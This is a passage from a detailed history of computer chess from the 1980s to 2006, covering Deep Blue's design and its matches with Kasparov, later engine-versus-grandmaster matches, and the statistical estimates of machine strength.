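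Two extra plies from null-move pruning helped slow machines most, because extra plies had added more rating points at shallow depths in Heinz's experiment. Commercial programmers also had more reason to use it, since they couldn't give customers a faster processor, whereas Hsu's team could build one. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu write that programs using null moves or similar pruning won every world computer championship from 1992 on, and that Deep Blue was probably the last of the great full-width searchers. Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, had tested the null move himself.

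### The upsets

World championship games were played at the usual tournament pace of about three minutes a move, so small machines did not benefit from fast time controls. At Cologne in 1986, Dutch programmer Ed Schröder's little-known microprocessor program, Rebel, had the better position in its last game. A win would have made it the first microcomputer program to take the open title, but it lost the advantage and Cray Blitz kept the title. Three years later, a Mephisto beat Deep Thought in one game at the North American championship.

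Schröder won the title at Madrid in November 1992. His program, now called Gideon, ran on the ChessMachine, an ARM2 processor card that plugged into an ordinary PC. The Chess Programming Wiki's *WCCC 1992* records that it scored 4½ out of 5, half a point more than Zugzwang, which used 1,024 processors. Gideon beat Hitech in the second round and the Spracklens' last program in the final round. But Deep Thought and Cray Blitz did not play, and Hitech was not using the search method that had earned its 2405 rating. Gideon's win showed that a PC card could beat large parallel computers, but not whether it could beat the best custom machine.

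Kasparov lost in the next two upsets, both in much faster games. In Munich in May 1994, Fritz 2 on a Pentium beat him and several other leading grandmasters in five-minute games, as The Independent's *Chess* reported. At the end of August, Chess Genius 2, by the British programmer Richard Lang, knocked him out of a tournament in London. Each side had 25 minutes for the whole game, according to The Independent's *Etcetera / Chess*. The software cost £89 and the computer, a 90 MHz Pentium, cost under £2,000, according to Johnstone (1995), *How Kasparov beat a Genius*. The program examined about 100,000 positions a second.

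The short games helped Genius a good deal. Twenty-five minutes for 40 moves is about 37 seconds a move, a fifth of the tournament allowance. If each extra ply takes six times the work, a program with a fifth of the time searches a little less than one ply less deeply. A person in a hurry can lose much more than that by overlooking a single move. Johnstone reported that humans still seemed to have the edge when games lasted longer than 25 minutes a side. Kasparov won the return match in Cologne in May 1995 by 1½–½ at the same speed, even though the processor was a third faster, according to The Independent. He had practised against the program for about 36 hours and won the first game by offering two pawns as bait, but he said afterwards that he could have lost.

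Later that month, at the world computer championship in Hong Kong, Fritz met a prototype of Deep Blue that still used Deep Thought's hardware. Fritz won, tied for first with Star Socrates on 4 out of 5 and took the playoff. The prototype finished third with 3½, according to Game-AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*. (ChessBase's *Thirty years happy birthday Fritz 2* puts the event in 1996, but Hsu wrote about it in June 1995.)

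Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveiled its Deep Blue chess supercomputer prototype 30 years ago today* credits Fritz's win over the Deep Blue prototype to Fritz's opening book and chess knowledge. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, agreed about the book. Fritz reached a known position by an unusual order of moves, and the prototype's book, which the team had generated automatically, ended at that position. The prototype then castled, a serious mistake. It later found a move that Hsu thought might have held the position, but the telephone line failed, and after the restart it had too little time to find the move again. Hsu had put Fritz's chances at about 10% before the game, since the prototype had easily won their test games. He had an obvious interest in that estimate, but one game gives little reason to reject it.

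### How far behind were they?

Ratings give a better idea of the lag than single games do, though the two kinds of machine had ratings on different scales. The custom machines earned US ratings against people, while the Swedish list came from games between computers. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*, reprinted the list of April 1995 with advice to add 180 points for a US equivalent, but also warned that the difference could be anything from 50 to 250. That list has the same machines about 100 points higher than the table above, probably because the association later lowered its whole scale. With both adjustments, the first shop-bought programs to match each custom machine were:

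| Custom machine | US rating | Shop-bought match, adding 180 | Lag in years | Lag if the difference was 50 to 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1983 | 2203 | Mephisto Dallas, 1987 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Hitech, 1988 | 2405 | Mephisto Portorose, 1990 | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 2552 | Genius 3.0 on a Pentium, 1995 | 5 | 3 to 7 |

So the lag was probably between two and seven years. Deep Thought had been playing at about its 1990 level since late 1988, which would lengthen its lead by a year or two. The figures are too rough to show whether the lag was growing or shrinking.

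### What each route cost

The price of the equipment hardly distinguishes custom chess hardware from commercial machines and programs. Belle cost $17,000 and the students built Deep Thought for about $5,000, while Pribut put the most expensive dedicated machines at around $10,000 and the cheapest software at $30. Commercial programs took no less work. Lang started in 1981 and Schröder in 1980, and each spent more than a decade on his program before its best-known win.

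More of that work lasted on home computers. Schröder moved Rebel from early home computers to Mephisto machines, then to the ARM card and finally to the PC, keeping what he had learned each time. Faster processors also made the programs stronger. In the April 1995 list, Genius 3.0 is rated 71 points higher on a 90 MHz Pentium than on a 486, MChess Pro 4.0 is 64 points higher and Hiarcs 3.0 is 73 points higher. Each rating has an error margin of roughly 30 to 70 points, but the three gains agree closely. Better software added about as much. On the 486, Genius rose by 83 points between versions 1.0 and 3.0.

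Hsu's team needed a new chip for its next big gain in speed. Until that was ready, the prototype had to use Deep Thought's chip, which couldn't detect repeated positions. Hsu thought that if it could, the prototype would have found that castling against Fritz allowed at least a draw by repetition, and would have played a different move. The team tested the new chip in a simulation that searched about one position a second. This required the team's only computer with enough memory, so the prototype stood idle for most of the six months before Hong Kong.

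Later evidence also suggests that home computers could have supported much stronger play than the programs of the time achieved, a situation called hardware overhang. In 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* slowed down Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, to the speeds of older PCs. With the computing power of a 1997 home computer, it played at about Kasparov's level, a level that the PC programs on sale did not reach until about 2006. The slowed speeds only approximate those of old processors, and nobody in the 1990s knew how to write Stockfish 8.

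With the methods they did know, custom chips were the quickest way to the top. Hsu expected each new chip to search 3 to 5 million positions a second, 30 to 50 times as many as Genius on a Pentium. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they would take about ten years to catch up with a single chip, and the plan called for 128 to 512 chips. Positions per second exaggerate the advantage, as the comparison between Belle and Cray Blitz had shown, and some of the work is wasted when many chips search together. But even a few years' lead mattered to a team that wanted to be the first to beat the world champion. At the end of the Hong Kong championship, IBM announced a six-game match against Kasparov for February 1996, to be played at the slow time control at which PC programs had done worst against people.

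## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1996 and 1997

In 1995, Hsu and colleagues at IBM showed how they used the relation between search depth and rating to calculate how fast Deep Blue had to be. They put Kasparov's advantage over Deep Thought in 1989 at 550 rating points, including 200 for having studied its games. At 200 points per ply, closing that gap takes about three more plies. If each ply multiplies the work by six, three plies require 216 times Deep Thought's speed of 700,000 positions a second, or about 150 million positions a second.

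At that rate, a tenfold increase in speed is worth about 260 points. The team pointed out that Chess 4.5 had gained more than 200 points on a computer ten times as fast. Their argument was weakest in assuming that each new ply would add as much as the last. They wrote that later machines had shown no sign of the shrinking gains Thompson found with Belle. But at the rates Heinz measured with Fritz for the tenth, eleventh and twelfth plies, three plies add about 290 points, roughly half of what the team needed.

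They were nevertheless confident. They expected a single new chip to match the speed of Deep Thought 2, an interim machine rated close to 2600 on the international scale, which searched 3 to 5 million positions a second. They thought one card with eight chips could conceivably play Kasparov on even terms if he had not prepared.

### The 1996 match

Deep Blue had 216 chips when it played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. They ran inside an IBM computer made up of 36 linked workstations and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The full machine had never played under tournament conditions before.

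Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match in 37 moves, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal tournament pace. Kasparov won the match 4–2, though some accounts mistakenly date Deep Blue's match victory to 1996 because of that first game. He won the second game in 73 moves, after a configuration error had left the machine without its opening book. The next two games were draws. In the fifth, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves, the IBM team refused, and Deep Blue lost. He won the last game by playing slowly and cramping the machine's pieces until they had almost no useful moves.

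Hsu concluded that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses during the first four games and then won the last two easily. This suggests that speed alone was not enough, but the match doesn't quite prove it, because the machine had reached at most two thirds of the speed the team had calculated it would need.

### What the team changed

Hot Chips conference slides on the chip describe Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. Tournament opponents play the machine only once, while a grandmaster in a match can find a weakness and exploit it again in the next game. The team therefore prioritized chess knowledge over speed for the rematch.

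| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the IBM computer | 36 | 30 |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 200 million |
| Chip detects repeated positions | no | yes |

Hsu redesigned the chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible. Software could change the weight of each evaluation feature separately, so the team could respond to a weakness overnight. The team did change weights between games in 1997. Hsu also provided a connection for an outside circuit that could recognise features missing from the chip, but the team did not need it in the match. Other new circuits skipped irrelevant moves in the last few plies and extended some lines of captures.

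The machine had become two to four times as fast, enough to search 0.4 to 0.8 of a ply deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that adds about 80 to 150 points, or fewer if each extra ply helps less at greater depth. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the machine another two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

### How the 1997 machine chose a move

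Deep Blue divided each search between ordinary processors and chess chips. For a search of 12 plies, it worked as follows:

1. One node searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand times as many positions as it started with.
2. All 30 nodes shared these positions and searched four plies further, again in software, which multiplied the number by another thousand.
3. The chips searched the last four plies and then followed captures, and some checks, until the position was quiet.

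The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so it could take time to select lines for deeper search without slowing the machine much. By 1995 it included a revised form of singular extensions, which search further along a line with only one good reply. In the 1997 match the extensions carried forcing lines to about 40 plies, while the ordinary search reached about 12.

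Each chip had 1.5 million transistors and ran at 24 MHz. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, that was only a quarter as many transistors as in a Pentium II, the leading microprocessor of the time. But Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. By that estimate, a chip searching 2.5 million positions a second did the work of a computer carrying out up to 100 billion instructions a second. The 480 chips could in theory have searched about a billion positions a second. In practice they searched 200 million, because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy on one search. At that speed, the machine examined 36 billion positions in three minutes.

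The evaluation function had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and added up the value of each piece on its square, with adjustments for some endgames. The slow part took 11 cycles and scanned the board one file at a time, scoring pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure, control of squares, king safety and many other features. The chip skipped the slow part when it could not change the result. For example, if the search was testing whether White was better than level and the fast part put White a queen behind, no bonus for good pawns could make up the difference. At realistic depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow part.

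The slow part of the evaluation was detailed. To assess the safety of a king that had not yet castled, for example, the chip calculated three scores: one for castling kingside, one for castling queenside and one for staying in the centre. Each depended on the pawns sheltering the king, the pieces attacking it and the control of nearby squares. The chip then combined the scores, taking into account how easily the king could castle and which place was safest. A program that scored only the king's present square would not distinguish a king about to castle into safety from one stuck in the centre.

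For the opening, the team prepared a book of moves. When that ran out, Deep Blue used an "extended book", which scored moves by how they had fared in 700,000 grandmaster games. In the second game of the rematch, the first nine moves came from the book, and the extended book guided play until move 19. Several grandmasters advised the team and served as practice opponents. Hsu credited one of them, Joel Benjamin, with ideas for improving the evaluation function.

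### Tests before the rematch

Early in 1997, a hardware fault slowed a single Deep Blue chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. This gave the team a useful test, in which the chip played ten games against two leading PC programs and won them all.

Hsu inferred with about 95% confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 points stronger. This is consistent with the expected results for a player with exactly a 200-point lead, who would score 76% and, even without draws, win ten games in a row only about 6% of the time. In 1990 Hsu had thought commercial programs were about 300 points better than Deep Thought at equal speed, so the new chip seems to have more than closed the gap in chess knowledge. After 30 more games, some with larger systems, the chips had scored 38 points out of 40. Hsu warned against treating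 this score as a measure of strength against people, because the chips won by repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the PC programs.

Games against the project's own grandmasters were more informative. Deep Blue Jr., a version running on one workstation, scored better than three to one against grandmasters whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. That score corresponds to a rating above 2700, among the ten best players in the world, though these were practice games against colleagues.

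### The rematch

The two sides met again in New York in May 1997, for $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser.

| Game | Date | Kasparov's colour | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | White | Kasparov won | 45 |
| 2 | 4 May | Black | Deep Blue won | 45 |
| 3 | 6 May | White | draw | 48 |
| 4 | 7 May | Black | draw | 56 |
| 5 | 10 May | White | draw | 49 |
| 6 | 11 May | Black | Deep Blue won | 19 |

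Kasparov opened the first game quietly. He later gave up a rook for a bishop and pushed his kingside pawns until one was a square away from becoming a queen. Deep Blue's last move, a pointless one with the rook, reportedly came from a bug that left the program unable to select a move, so it fell back on a safety routine. The second game offers a simpler explanation for the result of the match than the popular theory that Kasparov mistook this move for deep calculation and began to overrate the machine.

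By move 36 of that game, Deep Blue had a large advantage and could have won two pawns by advancing its queen. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to e4. Kasparov and many others thought no computer would pass up material for such a quiet move. Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

The next morning his friends told him he could have drawn. According to The Independent, in the final position he could have moved his queen to e3 and let White take a bishop. A rook move would then have either won the bishop back or let him draw by giving check for ever. One computer found a pawn move that seemed to refute this, but further analysis produced an answer. The Independent also reported that during the third game C. J. Tan, a member of the IBM team, came on stage to announce that Deep Blue had analysed the queen move for several minutes and judged it a draw.

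Kasparov began the third game by pushing his queen's pawn a single square, hoping to take the machine out of its opening book. He got a much better position but only drew. He was short of time late in the fourth game and may have missed a win. Later analysis found that he had a winning rook check on move 44 of the fifth game. Had he drawn the second game and won the fifth, he would have led 3½–1½ and won the match even after losing the sixth, although the later games might have gone differently if he had drawn the second.

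### The sixth game

With the score level, Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, a solid opening he seldom played. On his seventh move he attacked one of Deep Blue's knights with a pawn. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn on e6, in front of Kasparov's king. The king had to move, so it could no longer castle, and it blocked in his other pieces. Kasparov had to give up his queen for a rook and a bishop, and he resigned after 19 moves and little more than an hour.

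The sacrifice was well known, so some commentators assumed Kasparov had mixed up the order of his moves. A chess column in Cape Argus (2024), drawing on Hsu's book about the project, says the pawn move was part of his preparation and that he hoped the machine would retreat the knight. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* also says he knew the move could provoke the sacrifice. Kasparov later said he expected a computer not to give up a knight without a concrete gain. The gamble was reasonable because PC programs of the time handled the resulting position so badly that some programmers had blocked them from entering it.

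But the IBM team had put the sacrifice in Deep Blue's opening book, so the machine didn't have to find it. Kasparov's 11th move was the first new one, and Deep Blue played on its own from there. It handled the attack well, but the decisive move of the match is better evidence of how well people had prepared the machine than of how well it searched.

### The accusation of human help

Kasparov suspected that a human grandmaster had chosen Deep Blue's moves at the critical point of the second game, and he asked for printouts of the machine's log files. IBM refused at the time but later published the logs on the internet. The company denied cheating and said that people had intervened only between games, when the rules allowed the team to modify the program.

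The moves can be explained without human intervention. If Deep Blue had gone after the two pawns, Black could have pushed a pawn to e4 and got strong counterplay. That push comes at the sixth ply of the line, and Deep Blue ordinarily searched 12. Deep Blue instead moved its bishop to e4, which stopped the pawn. Because it also scored the activity of the pieces, it could plausibly have preferred this move to winning two pawns.

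Deep Blue also made a serious mistake later in the same game, on move 44, when it moved its king to the wrong square and allowed the drawing line that Kasparov missed. The mistake doesn't rule out help at an earlier move, but it shows that nobody was reliably correcting the machine's play.

The draw was hard to find. A participant in the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* recalled that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince others of it. Some people still do not accept it. According to Milos, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, the queen move draws even though engines at first show a large advantage for White. Another participant in that thread reported that Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* calls the final position lost after all. Tsvetkov also argued that White was winning, citing a score of seven pawns from the engine Stockfish for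 one possible endgame. An opponent got a level score for the same endgame from three engines, including Stockfish. Most of the analysis favours a draw, but engine scores do not prove it.

Kasparov had a better complaint about the conditions. The IBM team could study hundreds of his games, but it gave him none of the new machine's recent ones. In 1995 the team guessed that studying Deep Thought's games had given him an advantage of up to 200 rating points, so withholding Deep Blue's may have hurt his chances considerably. In 2016 he said that research for his book had raised his opinion of the Deep Blue team and lowered his opinion of both sides' play in the match.

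### What six games prove

A score of 3½–2½ is weak evidence that the winner is the stronger player. Suppose that half of all games are drawn, as in the rematch, and that no game affects the next. The rating formula then gives these chances for a six-game match:

| Deep Blue's true strength | Deep Blue wins | Tied match | Kasparov wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points weaker | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| 50 points weaker | 21% | 20% | 59% |
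| equal | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 50 points stronger | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| 100 points stronger | 77% | 14% | 9% |

A machine 50 rating points weaker than Kasparov would still win about one match in five. Deep Blue's narrow margin makes its win even weaker evidence that it was the stronger player, because a player who is 50 points stronger is only 1.8 times as likely to win by a single point as one who is 50 points weaker. Someone who thought before the match that Deep Blue was equally likely to be 50 points stronger or 50 points weaker should afterwards have put the chance that it was stronger at about 64%.

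The games were not really independent either. Kasparov later said that he never recovered from the second game, and after the last, The Independent wrote that he had played like "a man whose equanimity had been shattered". It added that Deep Blue hadn't played well enough in the first five games to threaten him seriously. Nerves are part of a match, but another champion, or Kasparov in another month, might have reacted differently to the same moves.

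### How strong was Deep Blue?

Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 for Deep Blue, from its score and Kasparov's rating of about 2815, and added that nobody should take it too seriously. The spread of the six results gives a 95% range of roughly 2670 to 3130. The other estimates fall within that range:

| Estimate | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2700–2750 | his 1998 chart of machine ratings |
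| Hsu | about 2875 | score against Kasparov in 1997 |
| Regan, 1996 machine | 2915 ± 200 | quality of its moves |
| Regan, 1997 machine | 2850 ± 190 | quality of its moves |

Regan also rated Kasparov's moves, at 2610 ± 235 in the first match and 2585 ± 260 in the second. Taken literally, these ratings put Deep Blue 305 points above Kasparov in 1996, when it should have scored about five points out of six but scored only two. Regan cautions that the method measures accuracy better than the ability to set an opponent problems. It may therefore overrate a machine that avoids small errors but cannot counter a slow plan. The margins of error are also so wide that the difference between the players could be zero in either match.

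The team's changes, the faster search and the tests against PC programs all suggest that the 1997 machine was better than the 1996 one, but twelve games against one opponent are too few to confirm this or measure the improvement. The safest reading is that by 1997 the best machine played at about the level of the best human, give or take 200 rating points.

Further games could have narrowed the range, but IBM declined Kasparov's request for another match and ended the project. By 1999 Hsu was starting a company to make a chess chip for consumers, and he thought a desktop computer with the chip might beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000.

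## From drawn matches to clear defeat of the best humans, 1998 to 2006

After IBM ended the Deep Blue project, the world's best players mostly faced programs that anyone could buy, running on ordinary processors. The main exception was Hydra, which used custom hardware. The games were slow, with about two hours for the first 40 moves, except for six of the eight played by the program Rebel.

| Date | Machine | Opponents | Machine's score |
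|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Rebel 10, one 450 MHz processor | Anand | 5–3 |
| July 2000 | Deep Junior | nine grandmasters at Dortmund | 4½–4½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, eight 900 MHz processors | Kramnik | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior, 3 million positions a second | Kasparov | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Deep Junior, Fritz 8 | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | 8½–3½ |
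| 2005 | Hydra, 64 processors | Adams | 5½–½ |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | 8–4 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, two 3 GHz Xeon chips | Kramnik | 4–2 |

### Rebel and Junior

Viswanathan Anand was ranked second in the world when he played Schröder's Rebel on the Italian island of Ischia. The program ran on a specially cooled AMD processor, which made it 25% faster than on a 400 MHz Pentium II, according to Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1998). It still searched only about 200,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

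The 5–3 score overstates Rebel's strength. Rebel won the four five-minute games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½. Anand then won the two games at tournament speed 1½–½, as Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) reported. Two games are a small sample, but Chess Genius had also done best against Kasparov when time was short.

Schröder's team had written special settings to steer a grandmaster into positions that suit computers. On Rebel's website (1998) they said they had been prepared to lose up to 5% against other programs, but the new settings scored better against those too. After a series of captures in the last game, Rebel had a rook and three pawns for two bishops, a two-point lead by Shannon's count. But Anand's bishops were far more active, he pushed two pawns deep into Rebel's position, and Schröder resigned for the program on move 38.

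Two years later the Israeli program Deep Junior played in a top grandmaster tournament at Dortmund. It won two games, lost two and drew five against opponents with an average rating of 2702, a performance rating of about 2700. With only nine games, that estimate is uncertain by about 160 points either way.

### Three drawn matches

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, played Deep Fritz, the multi-processor version of Fritz, in Bahrain in 2002. Newborn (2011) called the match the first chance to test whether Deep Blue's win had been a one-off. Fritz searched about three million positions a second, one sixty-seventh of Deep Blue's rate. Kramnik would receive $1 million for a win, $800,000 for a draw and $600,000 for a loss.

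Kramnik led 3–1 at half-time. In the fifth game he forgot why he had rejected a queen move, played it, and lost a piece to a knight check. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* says he still had 15 minutes for six moves. In the sixth he gave up a piece on move 19 to attack Fritz's king, hoping for "the most beautiful" game of his career, according to ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002). Fritz defended accurately and Kramnik resigned, though later analysis suggests he could probably have drawn. The last two games were draws.

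Kasparov began a match against Deep Junior in New York in January 2003. The score was level after four games, and in the fifth Junior sacrificed a piece on move ten. Nobody was sure the sacrifice was sound, but Kasparov avoided the risk and forced a draw by repetition (ChessBase, *Kasparov-Deep Junior draw after stunning sacrifice*, 2003). In the final game he reached a decent position but offered a draw, later saying he had been afraid of blundering. That November he drew a match with X3D Fritz, wearing 3D glasses to see a virtual board. He lost the second game because of a single mistake but thought he had outplayed the program overall.

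So the champions and the programs each scored nine points in these 18 games.

### How the rules helped Kramnik

Kasparov had seen no games by the new Deep Blue before their 1997 match, but the Bahrain rules gave Kramnik extensive access to Fritz. According to Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002), Fritz's programmer had to stop changing the code several months before the match, and Kramnik got a copy to practise against, with access to the same eight-processor hardware. If a game reached move 56, he could adjourn until the next day and use Fritz to analyse the position overnight.

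A player with a fixed copy of a program can look for a winning line at home and repeat it in the match. The Fritz team's main defence against this was the opening book. Between games, the team could change which of the book's lines the program was more likely to play and add at most ten plies of new moves. The organisers argued that a prepared win would therefore work only once, in answers that Laight (2001) reposted in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*.

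But Kramnik could prepare for a type of position without having to repeat a whole game. Fritz calculated best when there were many checks, captures and threats, so Kramnik exchanged queens early and aimed for closed positions, much as Levy had done in the 1970s. In the first game Fritz won a pawn, but its evaluation couldn't account for Kramnik's blockade, which made the pawn useless.

Frans Morsch, Fritz's programmer, complained after three games that Kramnik had got the positions he wanted every time. The team then changed its choice of openings, and Kohlmeyer's eyewitness account, *20 years ago* (2022), says there were no more early queen exchanges in the second half. Kohlmeyer also blames the heat and Kramnik's growing tiredness for the two losses. The change of openings probably helped Fritz, but Kramnik's own decisions were a more direct cause of both losses.

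It is hard to say how many points the rules were worth to Kramnik. Kasparov also drew against Junior without asking for any of Kramnik's advantages, but both the player and the program were different.

The rules for the 2006 match in Bonn were similar. Kramnik received the final program by 1 October, almost two months before the first game, and after that the team could fix bugs but not add chess knowledge. He could again adjourn after 56 moves. ChessPro's *Match Rules* adds two restrictions on Fritz:

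- While Fritz was playing from its opening book, Kramnik could see the book on a screen, including how strongly the program preferred each move.
- Fritz could use tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces, only for positions with five pieces or fewer, although six-piece tables already existed.

### An anti-computer game that worked

In the second game in Bahrain, Kramnik moved his king on move nine, which took Fritz out of its opening book. Three moves later, Fritz returned a bishop to its starting square. Fritz calculated that Kramnik's best reply was a knight retreat, after which both sides would repeat moves and draw. Kramnik had no reason to retreat, so the bishop move wasted time.

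Kramnik then slowly improved his position. On move 27 Fritz started a combination he had completely overlooked, and for a moment he thought he had lost. But he found a way to keep part of his advantage, and his active king and rook tied down Fritz's pieces. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) describes the final position, with only kings and pawns, as hopeless for Fritz, though the winning lines were so long that the grandmaster Nigel Short thought Fritz's team should have played on.

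Even here the method nearly failed, because a slow plan gives the program many moves in which to find a tactic, and the human player has to spot every tactic.

### A won ending that slipped away

By 2006 Fritz was searching eight to nine million positions a second. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, describes a screen that showed it reaching 18 plies in 28 seconds, compared with Deep Blue's 12 plies or so in about three minutes. Fritz searched far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, so most of the extra depth must have come from pruning more lines. The two depths aren't quite comparable, because a program that prunes heavily examines many lines less deeply.

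Fritz's team had skipped recent computer tournaments to prepare for a human who would lock up the pawns. Kramnik estimated his chances at 40 to 50%.

In the first game Kramnik exchanged queens on move 17 and got the kind of position he wanted. Fritz had a strong-looking bishop on an open diagonal and did not exchange it for Kramnik's knight, which looked poorly placed. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, in notes that Friedel reprints, thought most human players would have made the exchange and come close to a draw. Kramnik moved the knight to a better square, exchanged the bishop on his own terms and later gained an advantage worth about a pawn by playing against Fritz's weak pawns. Fritz continued to evaluate the game as roughly level.

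Seirawan's winning plan from move 30 was to push a pawn one square, walk the king across to b5 and attack a pawn that Fritz's bishop had to keep defending. Kramnik instead made three inaccurate pawn moves in four turns, and the last gave Fritz's king a way into his position. The game ended in a draw on move 47. In *Solution to the historical riddle Kramnik could have defeated Fritz*, ChessBase later concluded, with help from readers, that Kramnik had almost certainly been winning.

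Fritz still misjudged this type of ending nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Kramnik's method failed because he also had to find a series of precise moves to win, and Fritz needed only a few slips from him to escape.

### The overlooked mate in one

Kramnik stood better for much of the second game too. On move 34 Fritz's knight captured a rook on f8. The knight now protected h7, next to Kramnik's king, so Fritz's queen threatened checkmate there. Moving the king would have led to a draw by repeated checks. Kramnik instead offered an exchange of queens, got up and was about to leave the stage when Fritz's operator played the mate.

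Kramnik said in ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006) that he had been calculating the line since move 29 and rechecking it after every move. He called the mistake "some kind of blackout". Alexander Roshal, an experienced trainer, suggested that players rarely see a queen giving mate with the support of a knight on f8, so the pattern didn't stand out. A grandmaster commentating on the game also missed the mate, which makes Roshal's explanation more plausible. A two-ply search is enough to reject Kramnik's move, so even a very weak full-width program would have avoided it.

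The next three games were draws, so Kramnik needed to win the last one to tie the match. He chose the Sicilian Defence, which leads to sharper positions than he had been aiming for. Fritz brought a rook into the attack by an odd route that amused the commentators, and on move 25 it made a pawn push that Kramnik had noticed only after playing his own move. Fritz won a pawn and then the game in 47 moves, according to ChessBase.

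### The one-sided results of 2004 and 2005

Between the drawn matches and Bonn, programs won three other events easily. In Bilbao in 2004, three programs played two past or future FIDE world champions and the young grandmaster Sergey Karjakin. Fritz 8, running on a 1.7 GHz notebook computer, scored 3½ out of 4, the same as Hydra on 16 processors. Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the three human players, scored the only human win, against Junior.

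Hydra then played six games against Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, winning five and drawing one. That score corresponds to a rating gap of about 417 points. Critics said Adams had prepared less thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik had for their matches, but preparation would have had to make an enormous difference to explain a gap that large.

Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz at the second Bilbao event on 21 November 2005. This is the last known win by a human against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

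### When machines passed the best humans

Four events have a claim to be the moment when machines left the human range:

| Date | Event | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | whether a machine could win one short match against the champion |
| 2005 | Hydra beats Adams 5½–½ | whether the best custom machine clearly outplayed an elite grandmaster |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Kramnik 4–2 | whether a program on sale to the public could beat a well-prepared champion |
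| 2006 | Rybka listed at 2902 | strength against other engines, placed on a scale meant to match human ratings |

The year 1997 is too early to claim that computers were clearly better than the best humans, because Deep Blue won by so little that luck could explain it. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 are also evidence against that date, but weaker evidence than they seem, because those programs ran on much slower hardware than Deep Blue.

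Hydra's result is much harder to put down to luck. If two equal players draw half their games, a given player scores 5½ or more out of six only about once in 315 matches. But Adams wasn't the world's best player, so being stronger than him didn't necessarily make Hydra stronger than everyone.

Fritz beat the world champion, Kramnik, 4–2, but by the same calculation an equal opponent would score at least that well about one time in five. Kramnik was rated 2750, so Fritz's performance rating was about 2870, only 19 points above Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. One of Fritz's two wins came from a blunder that Kramnik had never made before.

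The four events from 2004 to 2006 provide stronger evidence when combined. The machines won 18 games, drew 16 and lost two. If the two sides had been equally strong, the machines would have done this well less than once in 5,000 tries. Their 26–10 score corresponds to a lead of about 166 rating points, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 290. If the human players' ratings averaged about 2700, the machines were playing at about 2870. That figure combines several programs, and most of the opponents were below the very top.

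Rybka's rating points the same way, though its 51-point lead over Kasparov's best could disappear if the Swedish list ran slightly high.

The best single date for when computers passed the best humans is therefore 2006, when the match results and the rating list agreed. Custom hardware had probably passed them by 2005. Choosing 1997 instead would reduce the time computers took to cross the human range only from about 49 years to 40.

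### A grandmaster on a phone

In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It ran the Hiarcs 13 engine on an HTC mobile phone with a 528 MHz processor. Its performance rating was 2898, which implies that its opponents were rated about 2390 on average, so the result is better evidence of grandmaster strength than of strength above Kasparov's. A year before, an earlier version had a performance rating of 2690 in the same event, on a handheld computer with a 624 MHz processor.

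Pocket Fritz 4 searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. A slowdown of that size reduces search depth by about five plies, and better software had made up most or all of the difference in twelve years.

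## Putting engine ratings on the human scale

Rybka's rating of 2902 is one reason for saying that machines overtook the best humans in 2006, but that rating came from games against other programs. Elite players largely stopped playing serious matches against engines after that year, so the ratings above 3000 on today's lists come from engines playing one another. How those ratings compare with human ratings depends on how well the two scales match.

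### Two pools joined by a few games

Expected scores depend only on rating differences, so adding 200 points to every engine on a list does not change their expected scores against one another. More games between them cannot show whether the original ratings or the new ones are at the right level.

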